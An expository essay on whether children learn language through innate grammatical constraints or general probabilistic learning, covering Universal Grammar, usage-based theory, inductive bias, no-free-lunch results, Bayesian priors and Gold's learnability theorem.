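# General Probabilistic Learning or Innate Grammatical Constraints: Language Acquisition and the Inductive Biases of Learning Systems

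## What do the two sides disagree about?

Nearly all children learn to understand and speak the language around them within a few years and without lessons. Researchers have argued since the late 1950s about how this process, called language acquisition, works. Nativists, also known as rationalists, follow the linguist Noam Chomsky in holding that children have innate knowledge or constraints specific to grammar. Empiricists hold that children work out grammar from what they hear, using abilities they also use to learn other things.

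The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. The linguist Charles Yang, in *Universal Grammar, statistics or both?* (2004), starts from two facts that nobody disputes. A human baby can learn a language and her pet kitten cannot, so something in human biology must account for the difference. But the baby still has to learn, because sounds, words and grammar vary from place to place. The philosopher Gabe Dupre notes in *Innateness and Language* (2026) that children in Leeds say *cat* and children in Ljubljana say *mačka*, a difference that only experience can explain. No serious empiricist now thinks the newborn mind is a blank slate, either. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who built one of the most detailed alternatives to Chomsky's theory, credits children with innate systems for finding patterns, understanding other minds and cooperating.

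### Three questions inside one

The question "Is language innate?" combines two questions. One is whether a trait is innate or learned. The other is whether it is domain-specific, serving one kind of learning (here, language), or domain-general, serving many.

Whether a bias is innate and whether it is specific to language are separate questions. If an experimenter shows a child a dog and a lemur and asks for "the lemur", a child who knows only the word *dog* picks the unfamiliar animal, apparently assuming that the dog already has its name. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children have such a bias, and it appears so early that it may well be innate. Yet the border collie Rico, whose owners had taught him words, showed the same ability, which Dupre takes as a strong sign that the bias is not dedicated to language. Conversely, knowing that *walk* becomes *walked* is useful only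 for language, but every English speaker had to learn it. A nativist about language therefore has to show that any proposed constraint is both innate and specific to language, and a good argument that it is innate may not show that it is specific to language.

A learner has a hypothesis space, which is the set of grammars it can consider, and a mechanism for moving through that space as sentences come in. Either could be general or specific to language. The linguist Lisa Pearl gives the example of counting in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*. People can count anything, so counting is a general ability, but a child who learns by counting still has to know what to count. Yang's model combines a general mechanism with a language-specific hypothesis space. The mechanism is a rule of reward and punishment that psychologists wrote down in the 1950s for simple behavioural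 learning, and Yang applies it to a space of innate grammars.

Yang quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a committed nativist, in support. Fodor held that Chomsky could coherently claim that innate knowledge specific to language guides acquisition while remaining "entirely agnostic about the domain specificity of language acquisition mechanisms". If Fodor is right, the many experiments showing that infants track statistical patterns are evidence about the mechanism. A nativist whose claim is about the hypothesis space can accept all of them, so they don't necessarily favor the empiricists.

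Pearl draws the stronger conclusion that statistical learning could never replace whatever part of a child's innate knowledge defines the hypothesis space, because statistical learning operates over such a space and cannot supply one. That seems correct, but it supports nativism less than it might appear to, because an empiricist can grant that every learner starts with some space and still deny that the building blocks of the child's space are specific to language.

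### Universal Grammar and its parameters

Nativists use the name Universal Grammar for the innate, language-specific knowledge that they think limits which grammars a child can acquire. They have kept the name while their accounts of what this knowledge includes have changed.

In Chomsky's early work, a grammar was a large collection of detailed rules. The child had to know innately which kinds of rule were possible and needed a way to rank candidate grammars against the sentences they heard. Linguists came to think that this account allowed far too many grammars, and around 1980 Chomsky replaced it with the principles-and-parameters framework. Principles hold in every language, so the child does not have to learn them. Parameters are points on which grammars may differ, each with a small, fixed set of innate options.

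The usual textbook example is head direction. The head of a phrase is the word that gives the phrase its type, such as the verb in a verb phrase. English puts heads first: *eat sushi*, *from Tokyo*. Japanese puts them last, so that the same phrases run, word for word, "sushi eat" and "Tokyo from". On the parameter account a child knows before hearing anything that heads go on one side or the other, and has only to find out which. A few sentences containing a verb and its object might be enough, and the order in other kinds of phrase would follow without further evidence. (In the simplest models a single sentence can trigger the change.)

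Many possible grammars remain even after this apparently large reduction. As Pearl points out, *n* parameters with two options each give 2ⁿ possible grammars. Twenty parameters allow more than a million, and thirty more than a billion. Many of the sentences a child hears also fit several of these grammars, so even a child who knew the full list of parameters would find it hard to identify the right grammar.

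The theory also had internal problems. Linguists never agreed on what the parameters are. The framework also relies on evolution to explain much of what the child would otherwise have to learn, and Dupre asks what advantage could have led natural selection to favour a population with a head-direction parameter. Such worries helped push Chomsky towards the Minimalist Program in the 1990s. Its proponents hope to show that the part of the mind specific to language consists of little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one, and that older systems for thought, perception and movement do the rest. Dupre cautions that linguists still have to show that so little machinery can reproduce the explanations earlier theories gave. Some researchers, including Yang, kept the parameters, so anyone who claims to have refuted Universal Grammar has to say which version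 they mean.

### The usage-based alternative

Tomasello's *The usage-based theory of language acquisition* begins with communication instead of grammar. It argues that by about their first birthday, children have two sets of skills, both of which evolved for more general purposes before language existed. Intention-reading lets them work out what a speaker wants them to attend to or do. Pattern-finding, which covers categorisation, analogy and tracking which words occur where, lets them generalise beyond the utterances they have heard.

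An experiment by Tomasello and Nameera Akhtar illustrates the first skill. An adult played a game with two-year-olds in which a Big Bird toy always rode on a swing. The adult then picked up Big Bird and said "Let's meek Big Bird", but the swing was missing, so the adult couldn't do it. Later, when the adult handed the children a new toy and told them to "meek it", they went and found the swing. They had never seen the action while hearing the word, so simple association cannot explain what they learned. They seem to have worked out what the adult had meant to do.

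Grammar then develops from whole utterances. At around 18 months, a child who says *More milk* and *More grapes* has a schema with one open slot, *More __*. By about two, children use word order to tell who did what to whom, but according to Tomasello they do so one verb at a time. More abstract patterns follow between two and three. The result is a stock of constructions, which pair a form with a meaning or function and range from fixed idioms to patterns as general as the passive.

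The main evidence for the verb-by-verb stage comes from experiments with invented verbs. Children are taught a new verb in a construction other than the usual one with a subject and an object. Until after their third birthday, they mostly fail to use the new verb in the usual word order, even though they already produce many such sentences with other verbs. Tomasello argued in an earlier article that findings like these are a problem for any theory that describes young children's speech with adult-like grammatical categories. They are certainly hard to explain if a child sets word order once for the whole language.

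But other experiments support the opposing view. Dupre describes one by Letitia Naigles in which children of about two watched a rabbit push a duck down into a squat while both animals wheeled their arms. Some children heard "The rabbit is gorping the duck" and others "The rabbit and the duck are gorping". When later asked to "find gorping", the first group looked at the pushing and the second at the arm-wheeling. So two-year-olds can apply some general knowledge of sentence structure to a verb they have never heard before. The two results may be compatible, since Naigles's children perhaps needed only to notice whether the verb had an object, but hers makes it hard to believe that children of that age learn everything verb by verb.

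The two sides also disagree about what the child ends up knowing. Nativists argue from the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that children know things about their language that their input does not settle. Tomasello replies that this argument assumes children end up with a system of formal rules. If adults instead have a stock of constructions, he argues, there is plenty of input, because children hear the common ones dozens or hundreds of times a day. Nativists answer that constructions will not cover everything. English speakers accept *What will Selim sell?* and reject *What will Selim sell his car and?*, and a usage-based theory has to explain how they come to do so. On the constructivist side, *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for explaining how children build linguistic representations from their input.

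### Kinds of evidence

Much of the disagreement is about what children's input contains. Positive evidence consists of examples of allowed forms, such as "The rabbit disappeared". Negative evidence is information that a form is not allowed. English speakers do not use *disappear* with an object, so a parent who says that "He disappeared the rabbit" is wrong gives the child negative evidence. Parents seldom correct grammar in this way. Tomasello notes that Western middle-class adults do respond somewhat differently to well-formed and ill-formed sentences, though not consistently, and most theorists doubt that this is enough to keep children from using forms that are not allowed.

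Direct evidence about a construction consists of examples of that construction, and indirect evidence consists of examples of related constructions that bear on it. For example, a child who hears adults say "He made the rabbit disappear" rather than "He disappeared the rabbit" may infer that *disappear* can't take an object. One of the main disagreements is whether children can draw enough inferences of this kind, since a child who can will rely less on innate grammatical constraints.

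Researchers can use computer models to test how much can be learned from indirect evidence. A neural language model is a network of numerical weights, adjusted during training to predict words in text, that can assign a probability to any string of words. One test uses a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as *The keys to the cabinet are here* and *The keys to the cabinet is here*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Researchers can also remove every example of a construction from the training text, which nobody could do with the speech a child hears, and see whether the model learns it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026) makes clear that success would show only that some learner can get the knowledge from the data, not that children get it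 that way.

### What "innate" means

We have not yet defined *innate*, and the obvious definitions fail. It cannot mean "present at birth", because teeth are innate but appear later. It cannot mean "not caused by the environment" either, because every trait depends on the environment in some way, even if only because the organism needs food to develop.

Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, proposes that a trait is innate to the extent that one can explain its structure without mentioning information extracted from the environment in which it developed. A trait can therefore be innate even if the environment triggers its development or selects among outcomes, provided the environment does not also supply the structure.

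Two toy systems that take in strings of letters illustrate the disagreement. System E, the empiricist one, uses statistics to find the pattern in a string and reproduces that pattern. System R, the rationalist one, repeats the first letter of the string and ignores the rest.

| Input | E produces | R produces |
|---|---|---|
| aaaaaa… | aaaaaa… | aaaaaa… |
| ababab… | ababab… | aaaaaa… |
| all the king's horses | nonsense or nothing | aaaaaa… |

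The input causes the output in both systems. Someone who saw only E's output could make a decent guess at its input, but from R's output they could work out only one letter, however long the string was. R has 26 possible outputs, while E has as many as there are patterns it can detect. The two are indistinguishable on the first string. So even if what a learner ends up with matches what it hears, that doesn't prove it learned the pattern, since R also matches its input whenever the string uses only one letter.

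Dupre derives some rough diagnostics from this. The clearest sign of innate structure is information in the output that was absent from the input, since only the learner could have added it. A close match between input and output favours empiricism, but less decisively, because evolution might have built in knowledge of any feature of the world that stayed stable for long enough. One could distinguish learned from innate knowledge in such cases by changing the environment and seeing whether the trait changed with it.

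E is much cruder than any real empiricist theory, as Dupre acknowledges. A pure imitator cannot distinguish a sentence it has not yet heard from one the language forbids, and much empiricist work tries to explain how learners can.

The same account gives four positions on language:

- Pure rationalism: internal constraints provide all the structure of adult grammar, and the environment only selects among the outcomes they allow.
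- Pure empiricism: all of that structure reflects, at some level, the language the child heard.
- Weak rationalism: at least some of the structure does not come from the environment.
- Weak empiricism: at least some of it does.

The pure positions exclude each other, but the weak ones are compatible. If "some" means "some but not all", each weak position entails the other. Dupre defends both, and it is hard to find a researcher who clearly rejects either. Researchers still disagree about how much of the structure comes from the learner, which parts do, and whether those parts are specific to language. A bias towards regular rules that shows up in every kind of learning would refute pure empiricism in the widest sense, but it would not support linguistic nativism.

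The philosophers André Ariew and John Collins instead equate innateness with canalisation, so a trait is innate to the degree that it develops in the same way across different environments. The human skeleton is highly canalised, unlike taste in music. For many purposes the choice of definition hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* maintains that one can sensibly ask what is innate without settling on a definition, much as one can ask what people know without a theory of knowledge.

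The choice between these accounts of innateness does matter for parameters, though. A child's word order depends on whether the child grows up in Leeds or Osaka, so it is poorly canalised and, by that measure, not very innate. On Dupre's account it can still be largely innate, if both orders were available from the start and the sentences the child heard only determined which one the child adopted. A researcher who thinks of innateness as canalisation will therefore look for what stays the same in all children, while one who follows Dupre will look for structure that is missing from the input, and may find it where languages differ.

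## What is an inductive bias, and what makes one strong or weak?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's standard 1980 definition, quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's survey, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the examples. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness. A child who hears *walked*, *jumped* and *played* and then says *climbed* has gone beyond her data. The three verbs fit both the rule "add *-ed* to any verb" and the rule "add *-ed* to these three verbs". Whatever led her to the wider rule is an inductive bias, whether it is innate or learned, and whether or not it is specific to language.

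*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a number puzzle to show why every learner needs an inductive bias. A hidden rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner sees that the rule maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves and must predict where it maps 0.

Most people would guess 0. The three observations fit 19¹⁶ rules, about 288 quintillion, and each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 is given by the same number of these rules. One of them is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where counting returns to 0 after 18, as on a clock face. The product is zero at each of the observed numbers, so the formula agrees there with the obvious rule that every number stays the same, but it sends 0 to 9.

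A learner with no preferences treats all the rules as equally probable. Its observations eliminate most rules, but the remaining ones are still split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for every number it hasn't seen. Its chance of guessing right is therefore one in nineteen, the same as at the start. Even after seeing eighteen of the nineteen numbers, it could only guess the last one at random. So neither side in the debate about language can hold that children learn without a bias.

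Evolution could not have got the bias from experience alone and passed it on, because selection needs a starting population that already leans towards some rules. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one fixed rule from the puzzle. Each day a number comes up, and only creatures whose rule returns that number survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule gets those three right. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of these survivors gets through day four. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that populations in nature do start with a bias, because simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones.

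### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general result of this kind, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely speaking, if we count only errors on cases outside the training data, any two learning algorithms each outperform the other under equally many possible truths.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with a bowl of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A learner that always predicts "tasty" is right every day in one history and wrong every day in another. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three. The same counts hold for all 128 possible learners, including one that expects today to be like yesterday and one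 that expects the opposite, so each has an average error of one half.

The theorem's main limit is that its average gives every history the same weight. If all histories are equally likely, the past carries no information about the future, so no method of learning from the past can beat any other on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that nobody has justified this weighting. They defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on it, which is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. The weaker claim is enough here, because it implies that every such learner has a bias that suits some circumstances and not others.

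In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert calls the equal weighting of problems a tool for comparing algorithms, and he did not mean it as a description of the world. He adds that merely observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which algorithm suits them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, to try to describe how real problems differ from random ones. Almost all random strings are incompressible; at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets, most of the label sets shrank to well below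 the length that random labels would need. A learner that favours simple hypotheses should therefore beat chance on data of this sort.

Two objections remain. The first is that what counts as a short description depends on the language it is written in. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to describe the play to a reader who has a copy, but everyone else needs the whole text. The second is that the evidence for simple hypotheses comes from their past success, so using it to predict that they will keep working assumes what it was supposed to prove.

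I don't think either objection does much damage in linguistics.

Language acquisition researchers have to find out which biases children have and whether those biases suit human languages, but they do not have to justify induction itself. Human languages are not a random sample of possible languages, because each has passed through generations of learners.

### Hard and soft biases

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put numbers on a bias. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

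P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, how probable the learner treats the hypothesis as being before it sees the data. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. P(d) is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

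A hard bias excludes a hypothesis by giving it a prior of zero, while a soft bias gives it a low but nonzero prior. Computer scientists also call these restriction and preference biases. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described a common source of hard bias in early learning programs. Each program had a fixed language for describing concepts and could not learn a concept that the language could not describe, no matter how many examples it was given. The toy System R that Dupre describes, with its 26 possible outputs, has a very hard bias. A theory on which children choose among a fixed set of parameter settings also describes a hard bias, because any grammar outside the set has a prior of zero.

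Now suppose that grammar A allows ten types of sentence, all equally likely, and that grammar B allows those ten and ten more, again all equally likely. The learner hears a sentence that both grammars allow. Under A its probability was 1/10 and under B it was 1/20, so the sentence favours A by a factor of 2. If the learner starts out thinking B a thousand times more probable, the odds change like this:

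| Sentences heard, all allowed by both grammars | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 to 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 |
| 15 | 33 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,049 to 1 |

Ten sentences are enough to overcome the prior. If A had started with a prior of zero, it would still be at zero after ten million sentences, because zero times anything is zero.

Psychologists who build Bayesian models call this the size principle: when several hypotheses fit the examples, each new example favours the one that allows the fewest possibilities. If B were the right grammar, it would be a strange coincidence if none of its ten extra types ever came up. A learner can therefore abandon a grammar that allows too much without being corrected, which matters because parents seldom correct grammar. But a single sentence of a type that only B allows is enough to rule out A, which gives it zero probability, unless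 the speaker made a slip.

The calculation depends on how speakers choose their sentences. If the ten extra types together make up only 1 per cent of speech under B, each shared sentence favours A by a factor of about 1.01, and the learner needs nearly 690 of them to overcome the same prior. The principle also assumes that the sentences are a fair sample of what the grammar allows. If adults avoid some sentence types when they talk to small children, the absence of those types is weak evidence about the grammar.

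### When priors wash out

A prior washes out when the data outweigh it, so learners who started with different priors end up with the same beliefs. The number of sentences this takes is roughly the log of the prior odds divided by the average log likelihood ratio per sentence. Because of the logarithm, informative data overcome even extreme soft biases fairly quickly. In the first version of the example, odds of a million to one against A would take 20 sentences to overcome, only twice as many as odds of a thousand to one.

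Ebtekar and colleagues give a related guarantee for a learner that predicts by averaging over many hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. The learner loses at most log(1/w) in total compared with one that had used the best hypothesis from the start, where *w* is the prior weight of that hypothesis. If *w* is zero, there is no limit on the loss. If *w* is about one in a thousand, the limit is ten bits, which corresponds to the ten doublings in the table. This limit doesn't grow with the amount of data, so the average loss per sentence becomes negligible over thousands of sentences.

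But no amount of data will reduce a prior's influence if the data do not distinguish the hypotheses. In the number puzzle, a learner that only ever sees 4, 8 and 11 can see them ten thousand times without changing the odds between "every number stays as it is" and the formula that sends 0 to 9, because both predict those observations perfectly. The learner's answer for 0 therefore still depends entirely on its prior.

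According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, the data children hear do not distinguish between the competing hypotheses for some parts of grammar. Empiricists usually reply that the data do distinguish them, if only indirectly, and that children hear enough of this data. Much of the dispute is therefore about likelihoods, that is, how much more probable the speech children hear is under one grammar than under its rivals. Researchers can estimate this from recordings, at least for grammars they have written out.

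Priors also keep their influence when the data are informative but scarce. Childhood is short, and some constructions come up only a few times a year. Even a prior whose influence eventually disappears may explain which mistakes a learner makes along the way and how long they last, though not what the learner finally learns.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to neural networks. In its theory, a network balances the length of a hypothesis's description against the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. With few examples, the network relies on simple features, including misleading shortcuts. It moves to a more complex feature only once it has enough data for that feature to shorten the data's description by more than it lengthens the hypothesis's. More data can therefore rule out a bad shortcut,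 but can also lead the network to learn a complicated and unreliable cue.

### Strength, domain and fit

People who argue about a learner's biases often confuse three questions: how strong a bias is, whether it is specific to one domain, and whether it fits the world.

The strength of a bias is the amount of evidence needed to overturn it. A hard bias is infinitely strong, while the strength of a soft bias is relative to how much data the learner gets. For example, prior odds of a thousand to one are hard to overturn for a learner who hears five sentences but easy for one who hears a million.

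A preference for simplicity can be both strong and general. In the prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, each extra bit in a program roughly halves its weight. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to write down than another therefore starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, whether they concern grammar or the weather. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured how probable the model made each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer.

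A child who starts with odds of 3 to 2 that a language marks plurals with an ending rather than a prefix has a weak bias that is specific to language. This bias would be useless for learning anything else, and a single sentence that was twice as probable if the language used prefixes would reverse it. Discovering a bias specific to language would therefore not show that it has much effect on what children learn. Nor would a proof that children need a strong bias show that the bias must be specific to language.

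Whether a simplicity bias is general depends on the notation in which the learner measures simplicity. A rule about phrases is shorter for a learner that already has symbols for phrases than for one that has to build them out of words. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that the choice of description language is part of the inductive bias. An empiricist who explains grammar by a general preference for simple rules therefore needs to explain where the notation comes from, and a nativist can accept the preference and claim that the notation is innate.

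The strength of a bias is separate from how well it fits the truth. In the number puzzle, one learner might consider only straight-line rules, of the form ax + b, and another only rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. With nineteen possible values each for *a* and *b*, both have 361 hypotheses, so their restrictions are equally strong. If the true rule leaves every number unchanged, the straight-line learner needs only two observations to find it, and the other learner never does. If the true rule is the formula that sends 0 to 9, the reverse happens. A strong bias lets a learner settle on an answer from few examples, but it cannot make the answer correct. Wolpert writes that how well a learner generalises depends on how "aligned" it is with the world.

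In one experiment, a general bias partly made up for a specific one that did not fit the data. Convolutional networks were designed for images and are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as flight delays, into an image with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to a general preference for simple solutions.

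### Where a neural network's biases reside

A network that learns some grammar without built-in grammatical rules still has inductive biases. They are harder to find because nobody wrote them down, and they are mostly soft. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the hypothesis space of such a network therefore includes rules that merely memorise nonsense. Yet networks of the same design generalise well from correctly labelled pictures, so something must make them prefer better rules among the many that fit.

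A network's biases reside in its architecture, its initial weights, its training objective, its optimiser and the order of its data.

A network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, creates both a hard and a soft bias. The hard bias is the limit on which functions the network can compute at all. Among the functions it can compute, the soft bias favours those that many different settings of the weights produce. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, perform a limited amount of computation for each input, and Goldblum and colleagues note that this rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

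A network's initial weights are usually random, but its behaviour is not random even before training. Goldblum and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, generate sequences of ten symbols, with new random weights each time. The copies produced simple repetitive sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained copies did so even more strongly. If a network has already been trained on something else, its initial weights also contain what it learned there.

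The training objective is the quantity that training is designed to improve, such as the network's accuracy at predicting the next word. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a case in which the objective determined which rule the models learned. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, learned to turn statements into questions with a rule based on word order. Other researchers later kept the same training data but used a more realistic objective, and their models learned a rule based on grammatical structure.

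The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights. The usual one is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has two weights, and any pair that adds up to 2 fits the data. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so if they start at 0 and 0 they end at 1 and 1, which is the solution with the smallest weights. If they start at 3 and 0 they end at 2.5 and −0.5, so the result also depends on the initial weights. For linear models, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent with a suitable start always finds the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data. Researchers disagree about how much this explains about larger networks. Goldblum and colleagues think the optimiser matters less than the architecture, because networks can generalise well even when trained without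 gradients.

The order of the training sentences makes no difference to a Bayesian learner that treats them as independent, because the product of their likelihoods is the same in any order. Order can matter to a network that goes through its data once, because each example changes the weights that the next example will act on. The same sentences in another order can therefore lead it to a different generalisation. How much order affects the result depends on the learner, even though the order itself comes from whoever supplies the data.

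## Does learning theory prove that children need innate constraints?

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can master certain collections of languages from correct sentences alone. Many linguists and psychologists took this as mathematical support for nativism. They reasoned that parents seldom correct grammar, so children must learn mainly from correct sentences, and because children succeed anyway, something innate must narrow their choices. Yang also counts formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can work out from data, in favour of Universal Grammar. In Yang's view, it shows that no realistically efficient learning is possible without prior restrictions on the hypotheses a learner considers. Gold's proof is sound, but concluding from it that grammar is innate requires several further assumptions.

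### Gold's theorem

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains Gold's model and corrects many misreadings of it. In the model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives a text, which is an endless sequence of sentences from one language. The sentences can come in any order and repeat, but every sentence of the language must appear at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. If it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess afterward, it has identified the language in the limit. It has no deadline and doesn't need to know that it has succeeded. To learn a class of languages, it must identify every language in the class from every possible text of that language.

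Suppose language L1 contains only the sentence *It's good*. L2 adds *It's very good*, L3 adds *It's very very good*, and so on. One more language, L∞, contains all these sentences, with any number of *very*s. Now try to fool a learner that claims to be able to learn all of them:

1. Repeat *It's good* until the learner settles on L1. If it never does, it has failed to learn L1.
2. Add *It's very good*, and repeat the two sentences until it settles on L2. Then move on to L3, and so on.
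3. If the learner keeps up, it changes its guess forever. It has been hearing a text for L∞ and never settles on L∞.
4. If it jumps to L∞ while hearing only the sentences of, say, L5, keep repeating those five. Either it returns to L5, and the process continues, or it stays with L∞ and fails to learn L5.

Every learner therefore fails on some text for some language in the class. *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) illustrates the two ways of failing with two imaginary learners. Bold Bonnie will guess an infinite language, and if the true language is a finite part of it, she will never hear a sentence that proves her wrong. Cautious Connie guesses a finite language whenever one fits what she has heard. One always does, so she never guesses an infinite one. The same dilemma arises in any class that contains every finite language and at least one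 infinite one, even the class of finite-state languages, which very simple grammars can generate.

The theorem is about classes of languages, so it does not make any single language unlearnable. A learner that always guesses English learns English. The difficulty comes from languages nested inside each other, not from the number of languages. Even in an infinite class, one sentence is enough to identify the right language if no two languages share a sentence.

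General-purpose biases do not help either if the class of languages stays the same. Johnson points out that the proof covers every learner, including those with preferences or limited memories, so it also applies to the philosopher Fiona Cowie's suggestion that a preference for more general hypotheses might make natural languages learnable. The proof also covers learners that use meaning and context, since each "sentence" in the model could include a description of the situation in which someone said it.

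### Are children in Gold's situation?

Gold's standard of success is very different from the one children meet. Johnson calls a class of languages "identifiable" if it meets Gold's standard, and "acquirable" if almost any normal child in almost any normal environment would learn its languages, or something close enough to them, within a few years. He cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.3 million sentences.

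Gold's learner, by contrast, has unlimited time but must succeed on every text, however contrived. A learner generally can't do this by a deadline. Suppose it must identify the language by the millionth sentence, and the class contains just two languages, which overlap. A text could begin with a million sentences that belong to both, and no learner could reliably tell which language it was hearing. Children do learn by a deadline, so they must be relying on people not talking to them like that. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't stop calculators from being useful.

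Gold also requires the learner to get the language exactly right. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, observe that even native speakers of the same language don't match each other exactly. If two speakers differ on one rule, they may disagree about infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody will ever say.

### The subset problem

A related difficulty arises even without perverse texts. Suppose a child learning English guesses a grammar that allows every English sentence, plus some that English doesn't allow, such as *Kicked Mary the boy*. Every English sentence she hears will fit this grammar. This is an example of the subset problem, in which positive examples cannot prove the learner's guess wrong because the true language is a subset of the guessed one.

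One proposed solution is the subset principle, under which the learner chooses the smallest language that fits the data and moves to a larger one only when a sentence requires it. A child who starts with a fixed word order can adopt a freer grammar after hearing freely ordered sentences, but a child who starts with the freer grammar would hear no sentence that requires giving it up.

The principle has drawbacks. A learner must be able to tell which grammars generate smaller languages, and nativists can reasonably ask where this information comes from. The principle also gives the learner no way to return to a smaller language, so a child who takes an adult's slip of the tongue for a correct sentence may be stuck with the larger one. In Gold's class, it also leads to Cautious Connie's failure.

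The subset problem may not be specific to language. Chater (2004) argues in *What can be learned from positive data?* that if the problem applied to language, it would apply to all learning from experience. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, can't strictly rule out that swans come in every colour, but may sensibly doubt that green ones are common.

### Learning from probable samples

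That inference uses how often things occur, which Gold's model leaves out. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, included frequency by adding probabilities to context-free grammars, whose rules can expand a symbol regardless of what surrounds it. Each option in a rule has a probability. His learner starts with a prior over these grammars, updates it by Bayes' rule and guesses the most probable grammar.

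One of his examples uses a sample of ten strings, including *aba* and *bbaa*. One grammar allows any string of *a*s and *b*s, while another allows only strings with an even number of *a*s. All ten strings fit both, so a learner that starts with the first grammar faces the subset problem.

Horning's prior makes the first grammar 256 times more probable, because it is simpler. But that grammar chooses among four equally likely options at each letter (*a* or *b*, and whether to stop), and the second among only three. Each letter therefore favours the second grammar by a factor of 4/3. The strings contain 32 letters between them:

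(4/3)³² ÷ 256 ≈ 39

The second grammar ends up about 39 times more probable than the first. (Horning gives 44, because he rounded a logarithm.) The first grammar was consistent with every string, but the size principle lowered its probability.

Horning proved that as the sample grows, the probability of drawing one that would mislead such a learner approaches zero. Gold's misleading texts remain possible, but random sampling almost never produces them.

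The proof requires the true grammar to be in the class with a nonzero prior. It also assumes that each sentence is drawn independently from the probabilities that this grammar defines. Sentences in real conversation are not produced this way, though Horning noted that the result still holds without independence if the relative frequencies of sentences converge appropriately. He left out meaning, and doubted that context-free grammars were adequate for natural languages.

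The search also requires an enormous amount of computation. Hundreds or thousands of grammars are at least as simple as the one for even numbers of *a*s, and millions or billions are at least as simple as a grammar two or three times as complex. Horning's theorem shows that the sample contains enough information to find the grammar, but it doesn't show that a child could carry out the search.

Chater and Vitányi drop both the restriction to context-free grammars and the independence assumption. They assume only that some computable process, possibly with random input, produces what the learner hears. Their ideal learner considers every program that could have produced it and gives shorter programs more weight. At each word, its overgeneralisation error is the probability it assigns to next words that the grammar does not allow. They prove that the expected total of these errors, over an endless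 stream of speech, is limited:

total error ≤ K(μ) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × K(μ)

Here μ is the process that produces the speech, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Because the total is finite, the average error per word approaches zero. A similar limit applies to how often the learner badly underestimates the probability of the word that comes next.

If K(μ) were a million bits, the average overgeneralisation error would be at most 1.4 per cent over 100 million words and at most 14 per cent over ten million. Nobody knows the true value of K(μ), but it may be far larger than the length of a grammar, because a program that predicts speech must also capture what people talk about.

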